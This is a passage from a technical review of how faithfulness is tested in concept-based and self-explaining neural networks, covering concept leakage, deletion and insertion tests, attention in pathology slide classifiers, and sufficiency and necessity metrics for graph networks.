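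Researchers disagree on whether binary concepts can still leak. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by definition, but Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found a weaker form of leakage in them. The training method may explain the difference. If a concept predictor wrongly predicts a black bill for only one species, a final layer trained on its predictions can learn to recognise the species by that mistake. Parisini and colleagues count a model as hard only if its final layer was trained on the true concepts, so it can't learn from the predictor's mistakes.

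A third remedy is to add a residual or a set of unnamed concepts, so that the named concepts no longer have to encode information they do not describe. Concept bottleneck generative models, an earlier design that Madsen and colleagues build on, also penalise overlap between the vectors of named and unnamed concepts. The drawback is that part of the explanation has no stated meaning. Parisini and colleagues warn that the model may rely on that part so heavily that it bypasses the named concepts. To reduce this risk, Steerling-8B's training procedure drops the residual at random.

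### Leakage in attention-based concept heads

None of these studies measured leakage in the Concept Transformer or another attention-based concept head. The indirect evidence of leakage in such heads is that the Concept Transformer identifies far more birds correctly than the classifiers that Saralajew and colleagues trained on the marked attributes alone.

The test with true concepts would be easy to run. A researcher would replace the relevance scores with the averages of the annotation table, multiply them by the trained concept weights, and count how many photographs the classifier still gets right. Scrambling the annotations would take one more training run. The published runs at λ = 0 can't replace it, because they don't constrain the code the attention can form. With scrambled annotations and a positive λ, the explanation loss would push the attention towards the same average pattern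 for every photograph, which would limit the codes it could form.

CTL and ICL would need adjustment because relevance scores sum to one, so they carry information about each other even if the network has learned nothing improper. With only two concepts, each score determines the other. Comparing the scores with plain yes-or-no annotations would count this as leakage. A fairer reference would be the annotations scaled to sum to one, as the training targets are. Relevance scores also depend on how much of the picture a concept fills. A large wing is a legitimate reason for a high "black wing" score, but a yes-or-no annotation does not record the wing's size.

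Rounding is also harder with attention. When five concepts share a patch equally, each has a weight of 0.2, and rounding would set them all to zero. A designer could replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for each concept and patch, but the average over 196 patches could still take 197 values, which is enough to encode other information.

In the original Concept Transformer, class information can leak only through the attention weights, which the explanation loss trains directly. Concept embedding models compute a new vector for each concept from each input, and their concept loss acts only on the probability that the concept is present. Parisini and colleagues found that these vectors carried more information about other concepts as λ rose. In earlier experiments on bird photographs, removing up to 90% of the annotated concepts left the accuracy of such models almost unchanged.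 Hong and Pavlic's variant of the Concept Transformer also computes its vectors from the image, so a higher λ might make its attention maps look better without making its concept vectors represent the concepts they are named after.

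## How faithfulness is tested and what each test can detect

Leakage measures check whether a concept score represents the concept it is named after. Most other tests change something inside the network or in its input, then compare the effect with the one the explanation predicts. Changing a concept score doesn't test the encoder. Changing the input photograph tests the whole network, but it may produce an image unlike anything in the training data.

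### Removing a concept inside the head

The simplest test sets one concept's score to zero and checks whether each class score changes by the concept's contribution. Every head with fixed coefficients passes this test on every input, because the test repeats the multiplication that produced the explanation. For example, the digit classifier that attends to "1" for every odd digit passes, since removing "1" takes away exactly the 3.64 points credited to it. The test does not examine how the encoder computed the attention weights.

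The test can still reveal software mistakes, such as displaying attention averaged over heads as if that average determined the contributions. If the tester measures probabilities instead of class scores, the result also depends on whether the remaining attention is rescaled.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a related test on their self-explaining networks. They removed one feature at a time, measured the drop in the predicted class's probability, and correlated these drops with the features' relevance scores, which in their networks are the coefficients θ_i(x). They compared their networks with LIME and SHAP on small tabular datasets, and also tested a digit classifier that learned its own concepts. They report higher correlations for their networks.

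As in the Concept Transformer, exact contributions do not guarantee that the coefficients correlate with the drops in probability when features are removed. Suppose a two-class model adds up three features with values of 0.1, 1 and 1 and coefficients of 2, 1 and 0.5. The contributions are 0.2, 1 and 0.5, and removing the features one at a time lowers the probability of the predicted class by 0.03, 0.18 and 0.08. These drops have a correlation of about −0.5 with the coefficients but above 0.99 with the contributions. A low correlation with the coefficients may therefore mean only that the features have different scales.

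A good result can also mislead, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed a feature by setting its coefficient to zero and left the input unchanged. They consider this more reliable than blacking out pixels, since the tester does not have to invent a replacement. But the network does not recompute its other coefficients, so the model that multiplies 2 by 3, with coefficients of 3 and 0, passes the test. Setting the second coefficient to zero leaves the output at 6, as the explanation predicts, although setting the second input to zero would reduce it to 0.

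### Deleting FaCT's concepts in order

FaCT's coefficients also depend on the input, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues let the later layers respond to each deletion when they tested it. They ranked the concepts in each image by contribution, deleted them from most to least important, and measured the fall in the top class score and in accuracy. Both fall quickly if the ranking is good. They repeated the test with two other rankings of the same concepts, one based on saliency, a gradient method, and the other on Sobol indices, which estimate a concept's importance from the effects of many random changes to the whole set of concepts.

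Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. Deleting concepts in order of contribution produced the steepest drops, especially in early layers. Part of the early-layer result came from the few concepts that are active in every image, since deleting those damages every prediction. When the researchers protected these concepts from deletion, the sudden drop disappeared, but ranking by contribution still did best.

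The comparison put the Sobol indices at some disadvantage because they were estimated from relatively few samples, which makes the estimates noisier. An earlier method, CRAFT, uses a sampling setting of 32 for its small set of concepts per class. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues had thousands of concepts and used a setting of only 4, because even that took more than 32,000 runs per image.

A deletion curve also depends only on the order of the concepts. Contributions of 5, 3 and 1 give the same curve as contributions of 90, 2 and 1, so the test cannot confirm that the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of a school bus's score. The test does not examine the layers below the concepts either, so deleting "yellow" would have the same effect even if that concept responded to the shape of a bus.

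Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked 38 volunteers to rate concepts from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent they were, based on the ten images that activated each concept most. The concepts included 200 from FaCT, half from an early layer and half from a late one, and 60 channels of an ordinary B-cos network. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts far higher than the B-cos channels. Some volunteers also saw heatmaps of where a concept was active, while others saw the same images without them. Early-layer concepts scored about half a point higher on average with heatmaps. However, the published chart of this effect covers only concepts that had averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and concepts selected for low scores tend to score higher when rated again, even if nothing else changes.

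The study is evidence only of plausibility, because the volunteers never saw how much a concept had added to a class score. Their ratings would have been the same even if every contribution had been wrong.

### Removing patches from a slide

When a tester removes part of the input, the network recomputes its attention. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on classifiers of pathology slides in *CAR-MIL*. Their model, also called CAR-MIL, has two attention modules that share an encoder and a final classifier. Training lowers the second module's support for the correct class while keeping its attention close to the first module's. The first module should then mark patches that support the prediction, and the second those that count against it.

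The CAR-MIL paper tests faithfulness by removing patches from correctly classified slides in steps of 1%, starting with the most important, and recording the model's confidence. CAR-MIL's confidence fell smoothly, but an ordinary attention model's did not fall steadily. The paper interprets this as a sign that the ordinary model's attention weights are an unreliable guide to importance.

However, Chraki and colleagues ranked the ordinary model's patches by attention weight and CAR-MIL's by the gap between its two attention maps. The smooth curve is therefore evidence for ranking patches by the gap, but not for ranking them by CAR-MIL's attention weights alone.

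Removing a patch can also raise confidence when the explanation is not faulty. With a linear final layer, removing a patch that scores below the slide's average raises the class score, even if the patch's contribution is exact and positive. The removal test shows that attention does not rank patches by their support for the class, but it does not show that the contributions are wrong.

### Comparing explanations with known evidence

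Chraki and colleagues also built bags of handwritten digits in which they knew what each digit was evidence for. In the first task, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 4 is evidence only when there is also a 3. The second task has four classes: bags with an 8, bags with a 9, bags with both, and bags with neither. The table shows how well each explanation picked out supporting and opposing digits, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The additive model uses Javed and colleagues' design.

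| Explanation | Consecutive digits | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, attention | 61.5 | 53.1 |
| Additive model, attention | 63.5 | 53.4 |
| Additive model, patch scores | 67.6 | 76.8 |
| CAR-MIL, both attention maps | 84.6 | 89.7 |

In the additive model, the patch scores did much better than attention on the four-class task, probably because they can be negative and so mark evidence against a class. They did only slightly better than attention on consecutive digits, where the meaning of one digit depends on the others.

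A low score in this test can mean either that the explanation misdescribes the network or that it correctly describes a network that uses the wrong evidence. The additive model separated positive from negative bags less well than CAR-MIL on the first task (an AUC of 81.0 against 94.1, where 50 is guessing), so its patch scores may accurately describe a partly mistaken model.

High accuracy also does not show that a model's attention is faithful. TransMIL detected the spread of breast cancer in lymph node slides with an AUC of 99.9, but its attention scored only 28.2 at picking out the tumour patches, compared with 93.2 for the attention of an ordinary attention model.

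### Inserting patches and recolouring a bird

Rigotti and colleagues tested the Concept Transformer's attention by adding patches of a bird photograph one at a time until the classifier recognised the species. They ranked the patches by each one's highest attention weight on any concept. The chance of recognising a bird reached half of its maximum after 34 of the nearly 200 patches in this order, compared with 60 in random order.

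The patches with the most concentrated attention therefore tend to carry information about the species. But the ranking ignores which concept received the attention. A patch that gives 0.6 to "black wing" would rank the same if it gave that 0.6 to "yellow forehead". So the test checks where the evidence is, not which concepts the explanation names. It also ignores the concept weights, so it cannot check a concept's contribution.

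Random order is also an easy baseline to beat, because a bird usually fills only part of the photograph, and any ranking that puts patches of the bird near the top should do better than chance. Adding patches from the centre outwards would be a harder baseline.

In a second test, Rigotti and colleagues changed a cardinal from red to blue. Attention moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", among other changes, and the classifier now labelled the bird an indigo bunting. The test used one photograph and, as with the misidentified cormorants, two explanations fit the result equally well. The network may have identified the species from the forehead colour, or it may have recognised the species first and then attended to the matching colour.

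Changing less of the bird would help distinguish the two accounts. If a researcher recoloured only the body and left the forehead red, attention to "blue forehead" should stay low under the first account and rise under the second. The researcher would need many photographs, because an unusual bird might also confuse a network that detects foreheads properly.

### An edit that exposed hidden evidence

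Azzolin and colleagues made edits of this kind to digit images they had turned into graphs. They gave two corners of each image a colour that identified the digit, then trained two self-explaining networks to classify the digit and to show only the digit and its immediate surroundings as the explanation. The explanations matched this target almost perfectly (F1 scores above 0.99), and most people would find them convincing.

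When Azzolin and colleagues gave the corners the colour of a different digit, accuracy fell from about 100% to 0.1% in one network and 3.4% in the other. When they blacked out the digit and kept the right colours, accuracy fell to 9.6% and 8.7%, about chance level. Both networks depended on the corners as well as the digit, but their explanations left the corners out.

The Concept Transformer's explanation loss could hide such reliance in the same way. The edit worked so well because the researchers had added the coloured corners and knew what to change. With real photographs, a tester has to guess what the network is using.

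A weaker kind of edit adds noise that should not matter. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to an image of a digit, which changed the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the explanations from several methods applied after training. Their own networks gave the most stable explanations. However, a label code would also be stable, because it changes only when the network's prediction does.

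### Sufficiency and necessity

Tests of self-explaining graph networks mostly follow one of two ideas. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation does. Azzolin and colleagues compared several existing metrics:

| Metric | What the tester changes | Result that counts against the explanation |
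|---|---|---|
| Fid− | Removes everything outside the explanation | The prediction changes |
| RFid− | Removes random edges outside the explanation | The prediction changes |
| Suf | Replaces everything outside the explanation with the matching part of another graph of the same class | The prediction changes |
| Fid+ | Removes the explanation | The prediction stays the same |
| RFid+ and Nec | Remove random edges inside the explanation | The prediction stays the same |
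| CF | Replaces the relevance scores with random ones | The prediction stays the same |

The network that counts red and blue nodes but gives a green or violet node as its explanation can pass both kinds of test. If the tester keeps only the green node, the network's answer stays the same, so the explanation seems sufficient. If the tester removes the green node instead, the classifier loses the signal it needs and becomes uncertain, so the explanation also seems necessary.

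Azzolin and colleagues conclude that necessity metrics are unsuitable for detecting label encoding. The last part of the network depends on the code, so removing the code changes the output even when the code is a misleading explanation.

### Testing the metrics on explanations known to be unfaithful

Researchers had usually judged these metrics by whether they agreed with human explanations or gave worse scores to more randomised ones. Azzolin and colleagues instead trained networks to give explanations that they knew to be wrong. The networks had to classify accurately while showing parts chosen in advance that do not determine the class:

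- the green or violet node for the coloured graphs
- two background pixels for digits
- hydrogen or carbon atoms for molecules
- a comma or a full stop for film reviews

They then calculated each metric's rejection ratio, the share of explanations it marks as unfaithful. A sufficiency metric rejects an explanation if at least one of up to 50 changes to the rest of the graph alters the prediction. A necessity metric rejects one if at least one change to the explanation leaves the prediction the same. Because every explanation in this benchmark is misleading, a good metric should have a ratio close to 100%.

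The table gives the range across three network designs (GSAT, DIR and SMGNN). A dash means the explanations had no edges to remove. EST is a new metric that Azzolin and colleagues propose.

| Metric | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| RFid− | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Suf | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Fid+ | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
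| RFid+ | – | 61–75% | 61–65% | – |
| Nec | – | 44–55% | 53–57% | – |
| CF | 5–50% | 91–95% | 55–69% | 23–42% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

Suf's results vary the most. It rejected almost none of the misleading explanations for coloured graphs but almost all of those for digits and molecules. It misses most of the ones for coloured graphs because it replaces the rest of the graph with material from another graph of the same class. If the original has more blue nodes than red, so does the replacement, and the network's hidden count gives the same answer.

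A check by Azzolin and colleagues makes the 99% figure less impressive. They trained the same designs to show all the evidence, such as every blue node in a positive graph or the whole digit. A good sufficiency metric should accept these explanations, but Suf rejected 35–86% of them for digits and 76–93% for coloured nodes, where it also accepted nearly all the bad explanations.

The coloured graphs show how a good explanation can fail Suf. Suppose the explanation is all 10 blue nodes of a graph that also has 5 red ones. Suf might replace those 5 with the 30 red nodes of a graph that had 40 blue ones. The new graph has 10 blue nodes and 30 red, so its correct class is different. For digits, the cause may be that Suf attaches the explanation to the replacement nodes at random, which produces graphs unlike any in training.

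### Adding parts of the graph back

The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which Azzolin and colleagues also used on ordinarily trained networks, adds parts of the graph back to the explanation. Ideally, it would run the network on every graph that contains the explanation and lies within the original, and record the largest change in the prediction. That would take far too many runs, so in practice EST samples these graphs. It keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half, does the same for the remaining edges, and runs the network on the result.

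EST was good at rejecting misleading explanations on digits and molecules, and it rejected about half of them on the other two tasks. When explanations showed all the evidence, EST wrongly rejected about 1% of them for coloured nodes and 1–7% for digits. Fid− and RFid− also wrongly rejected few of these, but they missed many more of the misleading explanations than EST did.

A calculation suggests that EST misses so many misleading explanations of coloured graphs because its random samples rarely change the network's answer when one colour is much more common. Take a graph with seven red and five blue nodes, whose explanation is the green node. A random half of the nodes contains more blue than red about 19% of the time, so 50 samples will almost certainly include one that changes the answer. With 70 red nodes and 30 blue ones, this happens about once in 60,000 samples, so EST will nearly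 always accept the misleading explanation. More samples help, and in one network, raising the number from 50 to 1,000 increased the rejection ratio to about 65%.

Taking more samples also raises the risk that an unusual graph will make the test reject a faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather reject some faithful explanations than let users trust unfaithful ones. EST can also make the opposite error, accepting an unfaithful explanation when it includes too much. It always accepts an explanation that shows the entire graph, as GSAT's explanations did for film reviews.

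EST also rejected only about half of the explanations that hid the coloured corners (50.7% for one network and 54.0% for the other), although changing the colours had ruined nearly every prediction. A targeted edit like this colour change is a more powerful test when the tester knows what to look for, but EST can be used without that knowledge.

A tester could adapt the idea to a concept classifier by keeping the patches that show a black wing, replacing random selections of the others, and measuring how much attention the wing patches give to "black wing". If that attention changed greatly, it would depend on something besides the wing. The relevance score would be a poor measure because it averages over all patches and would change whenever the replacements gave "black wing" more or less attention.

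### Which failures each test can detect

The table compares the tests on four kinds of failure. An invalid intervention is a change for which training has not prepared the network.

| Test | Wrong contributions | Invalid interventions | Label encoding | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing a concept in a head with fixed coefficients | Only errors in calculating or displaying them | No | No | No |
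| Zeroing coefficients and correlating the effect with relevance | Only coefficients that rank features badly | No | No | No |
| Deleting concepts in order of contribution | Wrong order, but not wrong amounts | No | No | No |
| Asking people to rate concepts | No | No | No | No |
| Removing input patches in order of importance | Wrong order, but not wrong amounts | Sometimes, because the network recomputes its attention | Only if the highlighted patches have little effect | No |
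| Inserting patches in order of attention | No | No | Only if attention is away from the evidence | No |
| Editing one property of the input realistically | Yes, if the explanation predicts the size of the effect | Yes | Yes, if the edit separates the concept from other signs of the class | Yes, under the same condition |
| Necessity metrics | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Sufficiency metrics that make one kind of change | No | No | Sometimes | No |
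| EST | No | No | Often, with some false alarms | No |
| Leakage measures | No | No | If the code adds class information to a concept score | Yes |
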